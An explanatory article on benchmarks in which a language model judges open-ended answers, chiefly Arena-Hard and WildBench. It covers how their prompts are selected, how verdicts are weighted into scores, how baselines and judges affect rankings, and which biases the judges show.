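# Benchmarks in which a language model judges open-ended answers: Arena-Hard, WildBench and their biases

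## What it means for a language model to grade open-ended answers

Arena-Hard and WildBench are two benchmarks from 2024 that measure how well large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) handle requests from real users. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, usually an answer key. The prompts in Arena-Hard and WildBench are open-ended, meaning that many different replies would be acceptable, so these benchmarks have no answer key. Instead, a second language model, called an LLM judge, grades the replies.

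### Why there is no answer key

MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions, so a few lines of code can grade the answers. For example, in a question about what happens if the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, the correct option is that the money supply will increase.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a request from the logs of a public chatbot in which the user wanted an essay on how the G20 summit affects the global economy. It had to be longer than 1,200 words, "beautiful and poetic", and full of empirical data, with some ancient Indian history. Code can check the length, but not whether the prose is poetic or the history apt. Comparing the answer with a reference essay would help little, since an equally good essay might not share a sentence with it. Another user asked for the complete file structure of a business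 simulation game. Two competent engineers would lay it out differently and both could be right, just as two different pieces of advice can both be good.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, fail on open-ended requests because they score a text by its similarity to a reference answer. The paper also shows how much a test with an answer key, such as MMLU, can miss. LLaMA-13B has only learned to continue text, while Alpaca-13B is the same model after extra training on following instructions. They scored almost the same on MMLU, 47.0 and 48.1, but when GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions out of ten, LLaMA got 2.61 and Alpaca 4.53.

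### Human votes and Chatbot Arena

Human graders are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an early benchmark judged by a language model, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and took about ten hours of labour with crowd workers, but cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes with GPT-4. Those prompts were mostly easy. Hard technical prompts need expert graders, which *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the LMSYS post that launched Arena-Hard, called "prohibitively expensive".

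People also disagree with each other. Four workers judged each of about 650 pairs of answers for AlpacaEval, and a single worker matched the majority of the other three only 65.7% of the time. One person's verdict is therefore weak evidence, and a usable human ranking needs a large number of verdicts. The GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 69.2% of the time.

Chatbot Arena collects human judgments of model answers from the public. LMSYS, a research group that grew out of UC Berkeley and several other universities, opened the site in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers from models the site picks. The visitor can then vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can vote on reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The site asks for a choice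 between two answers because its users share no grading standard, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, judged it too difficult to hold so many people to one.

By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. Most benchmarks with an LLM judge are meant to predict this leaderboard, which serves as their human reference.

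Turning millions of separate votes into a ranking takes a statistical model, and the Arena uses one from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model one strength number, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(βA − βB)))

If βA is 1.2 and βB is 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so A should win 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%, of its battles with B. Equal strengths give 50%. Adding the same amount to every β doesn't change these predictions, so the analyst fixes one model's strength at zero and uses logistic regression to find the other strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The fitted strengths also give predictions for pairs that no one has compared. If C has a strength of −0.1, A should beat C 79% of the time.

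The Arena publishes these strengths on the rating scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In November 2026 the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, the second 1,520 and the tenth 1,501. These ratings imply that the top model beats the second about 51% of the time and the tenth about 54%, so a model's rank can suggest a much larger advantage than the votes support.

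The Arena is too slow for a developer who needs to compare ten versions of a model within a week, because it relies on visitors' votes. In early 2024 it collected one or two thousand votes a day, and each model on the list had about 8,000 on average. Lin and colleagues add that the models don't all face the same prompts, which makes a fair comparison harder.

### Putting a model in the judge's seat

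Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also built the Arena, proposed a substitute for human votes called "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a strong model such as GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answers and returns a verdict. Others had tried the idea, but nobody had checked it systematically against human votes.

In the example that opens their paper, the user follows the question about the Federal Reserve by asking for three examples of how the bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B answers with three near-copies of one phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA trained on good conversations, gives three short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 compared the two answers and preferred Vicuna's as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

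In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to one prompt and decides which is better, and in some benchmarks also by how much. In pointwise scoring, the judge gets one answer alone and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10. Comparing every pair among 40 models takes 780 verdicts per prompt, and that number grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring needs only one verdict per answer, but it can miss a small difference between two good answers, and its scores are more likely than pairwise results to shift when someone replaces the judge with a newer model.

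The example also shows that a model can pick the better answer and still be wrong about its accuracy, though the paper doesn't draw this lesson. GPT-4 rightly preferred Vicuna's answer, which was clearly the better of the two, but called it "relevant and accurate". Vicuna had written that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. In fact, buying bonds raises their price and so pushes interest rates down.

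To test how often such verdicts match people's, the team had 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, where random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a real result but a modest standard, given how much the experts differed. GPT-4's agreement with the experts also depended heavily on the models being compared, ranging from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, where a judge is least needed.

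### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the win rate

Those numbers come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play. Each question has two turns. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. MT-Bench is usually scored pointwise, which means that GPT-4 marks each of the 160 replies out of ten and the final score is the average.

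AlpacaEval, also from 2023, compares answers in pairs, using 805 single-turn prompts from existing instruction datasets. To avoid comparing every model with every other, it compares each one with the same baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, with ties counted as half. If a model wins 260 comparisons out of 500, ties 60 and loses 180, its win rate is (260 + 30)/500, or 58%. The baseline's win rate is 50% by definition.

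A win rate means little unless the reader knows the baseline. AlpacaEval first used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as its baseline. GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, so a better model could score only slightly higher. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline, and a later version also adjusts win rates for answer length.

### What the first benchmarks lacked

MT-Bench's main problem was that it had only 80 questions, few enough that luck in which ones were chosen can decide which model scores higher. A bootstrap confidence interval estimates how much a model's score could vary because of that luck. The analyst randomly draws a new set of results from the original set, keeping it the same size and allowing repeats, then recomputes every model's score. After many rounds (LMSYS used 100 for Arena-Hard), a model's interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its scores.

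On Arena-Hard's first leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, with an interval from 57.1 to 62.8. Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.5 (38.7 to 44.0) and Llama 3 70B scored 41.1 (38.6 to 43.5). Opus is clearly ahead of both. The intervals for Haiku and Llama overlap almost entirely, so their order could easily be due to chance.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. LMSYS compared 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and found that MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, or about 43. MT-Bench also ranked the models in the other pairs, but their intervals overlapped, so there was no good reason to trust that ranking.

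Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two leaderboards agree on the order of models. A value of 1 means the order is identical, −1 means it is exactly reversed, and values near 0 mean there is no relation. If two lists of five models differ only in that one pair of neighbours is swapped, the correlation is 0.9. MT-Bench's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.91, but a value that high doesn't show that a benchmark can reliably order the top models, which developers usually care about most. The calculation treats every score as exact, and a list that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will correlate well even if the order at the top is close to random.

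AlpacaEval had enough prompts, but too many of them were easy. Lin and colleagues found "What is the capital of Australia?" in the set, and more than 20 requests for recipes. Only 6% of the tasks involved coding and 3% mathematics. Both strong and weak models can name Canberra, so a judge choosing between their answers has little to go on except wording and presentation. The benchmark's documentation recommended it for "simple instruction-following tasks" and warned against using it to decide whether to release a model.

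Neither of the earlier benchmarks drew its prompts from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Both also used a fixed public list of prompts, which can leak into training data, so a model may have trained on the test questions. The two 2024 benchmarks took their prompts from real users. LMSYS built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. WildBench drew on WildChat, a collection of a million logged conversations. WildBench's creators also wanted harder tasks, but they objected that more than 57% of Arena-Hard was coding and debugging, and they kept their own mix of topics close to what WildChat's users asked for.

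| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of prompts | Average request, in characters | Form of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80, two turns each | Written by researchers | 202 | Pointwise |
| AlpacaEval (2023) | 805 | Instruction datasets | 165 | Pairwise, one baseline |
| Arena-Hard (2024) | 500 | Chatbot Arena users | 406 | Pairwise, one baseline |
| WildBench (2024) | 1,024 | WildChat users | 979 | Pairwise with three baselines, and pointwise |

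The average WildBench request is about six times as long as AlpacaEval's, according to counts by Lin and colleagues. The extra length usually comes from conditions that a reply has to meet.

### What counts as bias

Harder prompts don't make the judge more trustworthy. A judge is biased when some feature of the answer or the setup changes the verdict without a matching change in quality. A judge that often picks the longer of two answers isn't necessarily biased, because the longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. To show bias, an experimenter has to change one feature while keeping quality constant.

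Some biases in a model judge are easy to isolate. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 an answer from GPT-3.5 followed by one from Vicuna, and GPT-4 preferred the first. When they swapped the two, it preferred Vicuna's. The answers themselves had not changed, so the order must have changed the verdict. To test for length bias, they padded answers with reworded copies of points already made, and some judges preferred the padded versions almost every time. A judge's preference for its own writing is much harder to isolate, because nobody knows how to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. The team saw hints of this preference but did not claim to have proven it.

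Adding prompts reduces the effect of noise, the random variation in a judge's verdicts, and confidence intervals estimate how much remains, but neither corrects for bias. A judge that overrates bullet points will do so on 5,000 prompts as much as on 50, so the confidence interval will narrow around the wrong score.

Human votes are also an imperfect measure of quality. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that voters favoured the answer on the left in battles the site started inside ordinary one-model chats. The site now corrects for this in its Bradley–Terry fit. In AlpacaEval's data, always picking the longer answer matches the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for an actual person. An LLM judge could therefore agree with human voters more often by copying their biases.

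## How Arena-Hard selects its prompts and computes its score

Arena-Hard's creators selected its prompts with BenchBuilder, a program they wrote to reduce a large log of user requests to a small set of hard ones. Language models do almost all of the sorting. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the program and the benchmark it produced, Arena-Hard-Auto.

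### From 200,000 prompts to 500

The team removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts from the 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, then sorted the rest by topic. An OpenAI embedding model turned each prompt into a long list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. The UMAP algorithm shortened the lists, and the HDBSCAN algorithm grouped prompts whose lists were close together. This produced about 4,000 topic clusters, and a language model summarised and named each one.

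GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt against seven criteria and was told to explain its reasoning on each one before deciding. The shares in the table come from a separate count, in which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 75,000 Arena prompts.

| Criterion | Question about the prompt | Share of prompts that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does it ask for a well-defined output? | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Does it test knowledge of a particular field? | 63.4% |
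| Complexity | Does it have several parts or levels? | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Does it need active analysis, beyond reciting facts? | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Does it need a creative approach? | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | Does the answer have to be precise and correct? | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | Does it relate to practical use? | 87.9% |

A prompt's quality score is the number of criteria it meets, out of seven. "Yo, what up my brother" meets none. "Who was the president of the US in 1975" meets four, because it is specific, needs knowledge and accuracy, and concerns the real world. A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane meets every criterion except creativity. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video meets all seven.

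The team discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every cluster whose average was below 5. Of the 75,000 prompts counted, 17.9% scored at least 6 but only 0.2% scored 7, so nearly every prompt that passes misses exactly one criterion. The team then randomly chose 250 of the more than 500 remaining clusters and drew two prompts from each to make the 500-prompt benchmark. Among the chosen clusters, a popular topic therefore contributes no more prompts than a rare one.

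Arena's launch post gives a different cut-off for clusters, an average of at least 6. Both figures could be right, because after prompts scoring below 6 are removed, any remaining cluster must average at least 6. The researchers don't explain the difference.

Labelling all 200,000 prompts cost about $500. The prompts averaged 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which makes 50 million tokens at $10 per million. Using the open model Llama 3 70B as the annotator would have cost about $45. Li and colleagues compare this with GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam written by experts, which cost more than $120,000 for 500 questions.

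### What the filter favours

Requiring six of the seven criteria makes it hard for some kinds of request to qualify. A request for a short story can be specific, complex and creative, but it rarely meets the criteria for technical accuracy or systematic problem-solving, and without those two it can score at most 5. A request for working code can easily meet both. This difference probably explains much of the lean towards coding that WildBench's creators objected to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects, and they give "Flirty Texting Strategies" as an example of a low-scoring cluster.

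The filter also lets in prompts that aren't very open-ended. The aeroplane problem gives a mass of 50,000 kg, a starting speed of 60 metres per second and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared over 600 metres. The only correct answer is a final speed of about 98 metres per second and a force of 250,000 newtons, which a few lines of code could check. Because the filter favours well-defined outputs and technical precision, it will tend to pick such questions, even though the benchmark is meant to cover requests without an answer key.

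To check GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the team compared them with the majority view of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 200 prompts. The labels agreed 85.6% of the time. If that rate applies to each criterion separately and the errors are independent, a prompt that meets all seven criteria would still fail the cut-off about 27% of the time, and one that meets only five would pass about 13% of the time. Wrongly rejecting good prompts does little harm when the pool is so large, but wrongly accepting weak ones lowers the benchmark's quality. Because no people took part, the check shows that several models apply the criteria similarly, but not whether an expert would find the prompts hard.

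Comparisons between models give stronger evidence for the filter. The team took 50 prompts at each quality score and compared GPT-4's answers with those of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model. GPT-4's win rate rose with the quality score. The stronger model's win rate also rose in two other pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet against Haiku and Mistral Large against Mixtral.

Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Arena data, using 20 models and one verdict per prompt. Arena-Hard separated 80.5% of the model pairs, slightly more than the 74.7% and 76.3% separated by the random sets. Its ranking matched the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.947 against 0.647 and 0.725 for the random sets. High separability alone is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is right.

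BenchBuilder also outperformed random selection on WildChat, the log of conversations that WildBench uses. It found 185 good clusters among 150,000 WildChat prompts, and the team drew 250 prompts from them. Model rankings on those prompts had a rank correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena, against 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts.

GPT-4 Turbo both selected the prompts and served as the benchmark's default judge, so it may have selected prompts that suit the way it judges. To test part of this concern, Li and colleagues had Llama 3 70B select the prompts instead. On ten models, the resulting set had a rank correlation of 0.964 with Chatbot Arena, the same as the original Arena-Hard, while two random sets reached 0.733 and 0.709. The method evidently doesn't depend on using the same model to select the prompts and judge the answers.

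### One judgement, step by step

In version 0.1, the original release, GPT-4 Turbo judges each tested model's answers against those of the baseline, an older GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge receives the user's prompt and both answers, labelled A and B, along with a page of instructions. It must write its own answer to the prompt before assessing the other two. It then compares A and B with its own answer and corrects any mistakes it finds.

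Next, the judge considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The instructions define all three terms. If a prompt is ambiguous, for example, asking the user for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing, and a concise answer is one that is "not verbose or excessive". The judge considers creativity where the task calls for it and then looks for missing information. It ends with one of five verdicts:

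- A is significantly better
- A is slightly better
- the two are about equal
- B is slightly better
- B is significantly better

Drafting an answer first is meant to make the judge work through the problem before the candidates' answers can influence it. An example in the paper shows that this doesn't always work. A user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a system for writing melodies in ordinary letters and numbers, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each wrote one. The judge wrote its own tune in D major, with three beats to the bar, and then compared the other two. It rated GPT-4's slightly better because it had a more traditional structure, and found no significant mistakes in either.

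Both tunes contain a basic error. They are marked at the top as having four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars have only two and GPT-3.5's have three. The bars in the judge's own tune are the right length, so the judge could follow the rule when composing but didn't check it when grading. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a judge can write a good reference answer and a detailed, orderly comparison and still miss an error that a musician would spot within seconds.

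The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time, because order alone can change a verdict. With 500 prompts, this makes 1,000 verdicts for each tested model, which Li and colleagues estimate costs about $20.

### From verdicts to a score

Arena-Hard's scoring depends on how strongly the judge prefers an answer. As Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, explains, each strong preference is worth three wins and each slight one a single win, while a tie is worth half. The tested model's score is its share of the total:

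score = (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ½ × ties) / (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ties + slight losses + 3 × strong losses)

Suppose the judge compares a model with the baseline on four prompts, in both orders, and returns eight verdicts: 1 strong win, 2 slight wins, 1 tie, 1 slight loss and 3 strong losses. The numerator is 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the denominator is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 16. The score is 5.5/16, or 34.4%. An ordinary win rate would be higher, at 3.5/8 or 43.8%, because it would count each of the three strong losses once instead of three times.

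A model can win most of its comparisons and still score far below 50%. If it wins 60 comparisons slightly and loses 40 heavily, its ordinary win rate is 60%, but its Arena-Hard score is 60/(60 + 120), or 33.3%. Arena-Hard's leaderboards call this number a win rate, but a score of 33.3% doesn't mean the model won a third of the time.

One argument for counting large differences more is that code that crashes is a worse failure than code with an untidy comment, but a plain win rate would treat the two losses alike. Li and colleagues also report that penalising large losses more heavily helps to tell models apart. They don't explain why a strong preference should count exactly three times as much as a slight one.

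The triple weights change published scores substantially. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page averages version 0.1 verdicts on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, where going from a slight to a strong win adds as much as going from a tie to a slight win. GPT-4o scores 0.668 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.460. With the triple weights, the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' paper gives them 79.2% and 41.5%. Both models move away from 50%, and the gap between them grows from about 21 points to almost 38. The evenly spaced scale would give the eight-verdict example 40.6%, between its weighted score and its plain win rate.

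The weights also make a score depend on how often the judge calls one answer "significantly" better. Arena's launch post compares GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judges of the same answers. Claude called one answer significantly better much less often, and it often treated errors in code and mathematics as minor even when it identified them. The two judges' verdicts were at most one step apart on the five-point scale 80% of the time, which the post counts as agreement. But one step can separate a slight win from a strong one, which changes the verdict's weight from one to three. A more lenient judge could agree on every winner in the eight-verdict example, call all four strong preferences slight, and raise the model's score from 34.4% to 43.8%.

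Arena-Hard fits the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted verdicts and converts each model's strength back into a win rate against the baseline. Because every comparison involves the baseline, this win rate equals the weighted share. With the baseline's strength fixed at zero, the best-fitting strength for the example is ln(5.5/10.5), or −0.647, which converts back to 34.4%. The regression becomes useful when it includes variables besides the models' identities, such as the differences in length and formatting that style control adds.

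Arena-Hard's confidence intervals usually extend about two points on either side of a score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.3%) and GPT-4o (79.2%) are therefore effectively tied on the version 0.1 leaderboard in the paper.

### What changed in version 2

The Chatbot Arena team, by then called LMArena, released version 2 as a preview in April 2025. It replaced the prompts, the baseline and the judge, and added a separate set of creative-writing prompts, which the original filter tended to exclude. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and Yorke's paper both use version 2 and describe its settings.

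| | Version 0.1 | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Content | Mostly technical problems | 253 coding, 247 mathematics, by Yorke's count | Creative writing |
| Baseline model | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |
| Judge drafts its own answer first | Yes | Yes | No |

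By Yorke's count, all of the new hard prompts involve code or mathematics, which makes them even more technical than the old ones. The judge's instructions for this set stayed the same. For creative writing, the judge no longer drafts its own answer and only compares the two it receives. This may be because a draft helps in checking a calculation but could lead the judge to mark down a good story or poem for differing from its own.

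The two parts of version 2 can rank models very differently. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and no correction for style, Liu and colleagues list Google's small open model Gemma 3 27B at 15.3% on hard prompts and 70.9% on creative writing. DeepSeek-R1 scores 36.7% and 85.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, run at a higher reasoning effort than the baseline o3-mini, does better on hard prompts, with 60.5% against 50.3% on creative writing. These gaps partly reflect the models' strengths and partly the different baselines. A score of 50% means matching o3-mini on hard prompts but Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, so an average of the two scores would have no clear meaning.

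Scores from the two versions aren't comparable either. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a model that NVIDIA built on Meta's Llama, ranks fourth of 72 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's averages for version 0.1, at 0.715. On version 2's hard prompts it scores 8.7%, the lowest of the 28 models with published results. Version 2 tested the same model with new prompts, a new judge, a much stronger baseline and newer competitors, and these results alone aren't enough to tell how much each change contributed.

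When Arena-Hard launched, its creators promised frequent new benchmarks to keep the prompts fresh. LMArena's official data collection, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, lists the dataset's last update as May 1, 2025. By December 2026, version 2's prompts had been public for more than a year and a half, long enough to have entered the training data of many newer models.

### Which judge, which baseline, which weights

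In the copy of the version 2 code that Yorke used, the default judge is GPT-4.1. According to its documentation, the official judge is Gemini 2.5 with style control, and GPT-4.1 is a substitute for people who use OpenAI's service. Two developers could therefore both report an "Arena-Hard v2 score" in good faith after using different judges. In Yorke's tests, changing the judge moved one model's score by up to four points, enough to change its place among closely ranked models.

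Model developers and researchers reported version 2 scores in 2025 and 2026. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page, which collects results from elsewhere, lists scores for 16 models and names Alibaba's Qwen team among the developers. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used version 2 to test models they had trained. In October 2026, *RSI Arena* (2026) reported 12.0% for an instruction-tuned NVIDIA model with its reasoning switched off and 0.6% for a base model, which has no instruction tuning. With a baseline as strong as o3-mini, weak models score so low that the benchmark has little room to distinguish between them.

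Some papers change the set-up further. *SPARD* (2026), which tests a training method, used the creative-writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and a version of OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. Neither matches the published settings, so its scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard. Scores within the paper are still comparable because every model faced the same judge and baseline. *SP^2DPO* (2026) kept the official instructions to the judge but computed a plain win rate, counting each tie as half a win. In the eight-verdict example, this would raise the score from 34.4% to 43.8%, a larger increase than many papers report for a new training method.

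Some sources also describe the benchmark inaccurately. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) correctly gives version 2 as having 750 prompts but describes them as evenly split between technical and creative tasks, when the technical set is twice as large. *SPARD* and LLM Stats both credit version 2 with a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. Li and colleagues measured that correlation on version 0.1, using a different judge and 20 models from early 2024, and after correcting both rankings for style, so it may not hold for version 2.

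The task name "arena_hard" can mislead users of EvalScope, a toolkit for running many benchmarks, because the task still runs version 0.1, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and no style control. It compares a new model with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the model will score far higher than it would against o3-mini.

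## How WildBench uses checklists and three baselines

WildBench also reduces a large log of requests to a small set of hard ones, but it aims to keep the log's everyday mix of topics. It gives the judge a checklist of questions for each task and compares every model with three baselines instead of one.

### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues started with WildChat's million conversations and removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000. They also removed conversations that were toxic, not in English, or longer than five turns, because long conversations tend to cover several topics. To remove near-duplicates, they compared requests using SentenceBERT, another embedding model, and discarded those with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two requests mean nearly the same thing. They kept only the last conversation from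 each device so that no user could fill the benchmark with variations on one task.

GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then analysed the knowledge and reasoning each task required and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". The team kept any task that at least one model rated harder than "easy". Arena-Hard's cut-off of six criteria out of seven is much stricter. WildBench's filter probably lets in more routine requests, but it doesn't require technical accuracy, so a difficult request for a short story can qualify as readily as a request for code.

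From the tasks that passed the automatic filters, the team randomly drew 1,500 with a mix of categories similar to WildChat's. GPT-4 Turbo summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove requests that made no sense. They kept 1,024 tasks and rejected nearly a third.

### Task mix and conversation history

WildBench's tasks fall into 12 categories, including editing, role-play, planning, advice, coding and mathematics. No category makes up half of the benchmark, whereas coding and debugging account for over 57% of Arena-Hard version 0.1. The mix reflects only what WildChat's English-speaking users ask for, and other groups may ask for different things.

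A benchmark's mix of tasks can change which model scores higher. Llama 3 8B SimPO, a small model trained further on preference data, beats the much larger Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 44.7% to 34.4% after adjustment for length. On WildBench's pointwise metric, it trails by 53.9 to 60.4. The small model does about as well as the large one on information-seeking and creative tasks, and over half of AlpacaEval is information seeking. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute the small model's lead on AlpacaEval to that benchmark's choice of tasks and to weaknesses in its instructions to the judge.

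A WildBench task can also include up to four earlier turns of conversation. In one example, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last value matching a certain cell. The user reports that the chatbot's formula doesn't work, then complains of getting the same formula again and asks for an alternative. The tested model must write the next reply. More than a fifth of the tasks include such history, which raises the average input from 979 characters to 3,402.

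The earlier replies come from the log, so every model continues the same conversation. In MT-Bench, each model's second answer follows its own first answer. WildBench's approach makes the comparison fairer, but it tests how well a model recovers from another chatbot's mistakes, which a better model might never have made.

### A checklist for the G20 essay

Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions. The team combined suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so that no single model would set the standard, and people then checked that the questions were clear and relevant. For the essay on the G20 summit, Lin and colleagues give six of the questions, shortened here:

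| Question about the essay | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| Is it longer than 1,200 words? | Estimate the length |
| Is it beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary? | Assess the style |
| Does it include plenty of factual and empirical data on the G20's economic impact? | Find the data and decide whether to trust them |
| Does it refer to the role of young people? | Find the passage |
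| Does it include ancient Indian historical references? | Find the passage |
| Does it have a clear and logical structure? | Assess the organisation |

Suppose a model writes a well-written 900-word answer on world trade that never mentions India. A judge without a checklist might reward the prose and overlook the missing history. With the checklist, the judge should answer no to two specific questions. The last question is about clear structure, which the user never requested but most readers would want.

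The checklist guides the judge, but no formula converts it into a score or verdict. The instructions tell the judge to consider more than the listed questions, and the required output has no place to answer each one yes or no. In a pairwise comparison, the judge analyses both answers and lists where they are equal and where each is better before giving a verdict. When it grades a single answer, it lists strengths and weaknesses before giving a number. Two judges could therefore agree that an essay is 300 words short, yet one could give it a 4 and the other a 7.

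### WB-Reward, the pairwise metric

For WB-Reward, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's. The tested model receives:

- +1 if its answer is much better
- +0.5 if it is slightly better
- 0 for a tie
- −0.5 if it is slightly worse
- −1 if it is much worse

The average over all tasks, multiplied by 100, is the model's reward against that baseline. It ranges from −100 to +100, and 0 means that the two models are level. The eight verdicts that earned 34.4% under Arena-Hard's rule (1 strong win, 2 slight wins, 1 tie, 1 slight loss and 3 strong losses) add up to 1 + 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 3 = −1.5. Dividing by eight and multiplying by 100 gives −18.75, equivalent to 40.6% on a scale from 0 to 100%. The WB-Reward score is higher because a strong loss counts as two slight losses, compared with three under Arena-Hard's rule.

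The final WB-Reward is a model's average reward against three baselines, which are, from strongest to weakest, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4o's rewards against them were 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3, which average to 35.7. The results below come from the leaderboard that Lin and colleagues published and don't include WildBench's optional length penalty.

| Tested model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | WB-Reward |
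|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −46.9 | 0 | 21.4 | −8.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | −71.8 | −44.6 | −27.8 | −48.0 |
| Gemma 2B | −87.8 | −73.6 | −60.8 | −74.1 |

WildBench uses several baselines because a single one can make results noisy and biased. The table also shows that a baseline separates models best when it is close to them in strength. GPT-4o leads Claude 3 Opus by 21.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline but by only 13 with Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B both lose heavily to GPT-4 Turbo and are 16 points apart against it, compared with 33 against Llama 2 70B. Weak models also bunch together on Arena-Hard version 2 because its baseline is much stronger than they are.

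The order of two models can change with the baseline. Claude 3 Opus scores higher than Llama 3 70B when Haiku is the baseline but lower with either of the other two. Llama 3 70B leads by 0.9 points on the average of the three.

The leaderboard provides a rough check on how much such a gap means. Each baseline is also a tested model, so the table has two scores for every pair of baselines, which should be equal in size and opposite in sign. GPT-4 Turbo scored 45.3 against Haiku, but Haiku scored −46.9 against GPT-4 Turbo, a discrepancy of 1.6 points. The other two pairs have discrepancies of 1.5 and 2.2 points. Llama 3's lead of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The same applies to GPT-4o's lead of 1.1 over GPT-4 Turbo at the top of the leaderboard.

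### WB-Score, the pointwise metric

For WB-Score, GPT-4 Turbo grades one answer at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, and this grade is called S. Answers that make no sense get 1 or 2, and poor answers that don't help the user get 3 or 4. An answer with factual errors, invented material or missing information gets 5 or 6, a good answer with room for improvement gets 7 or 8, and a perfect one gets 9 or 10. The instructions printed in the paper omit a "not" and describe a 3 or 4 as an answer that does help the user, but the word "poor" in the same line probably reduces the effect of this error.

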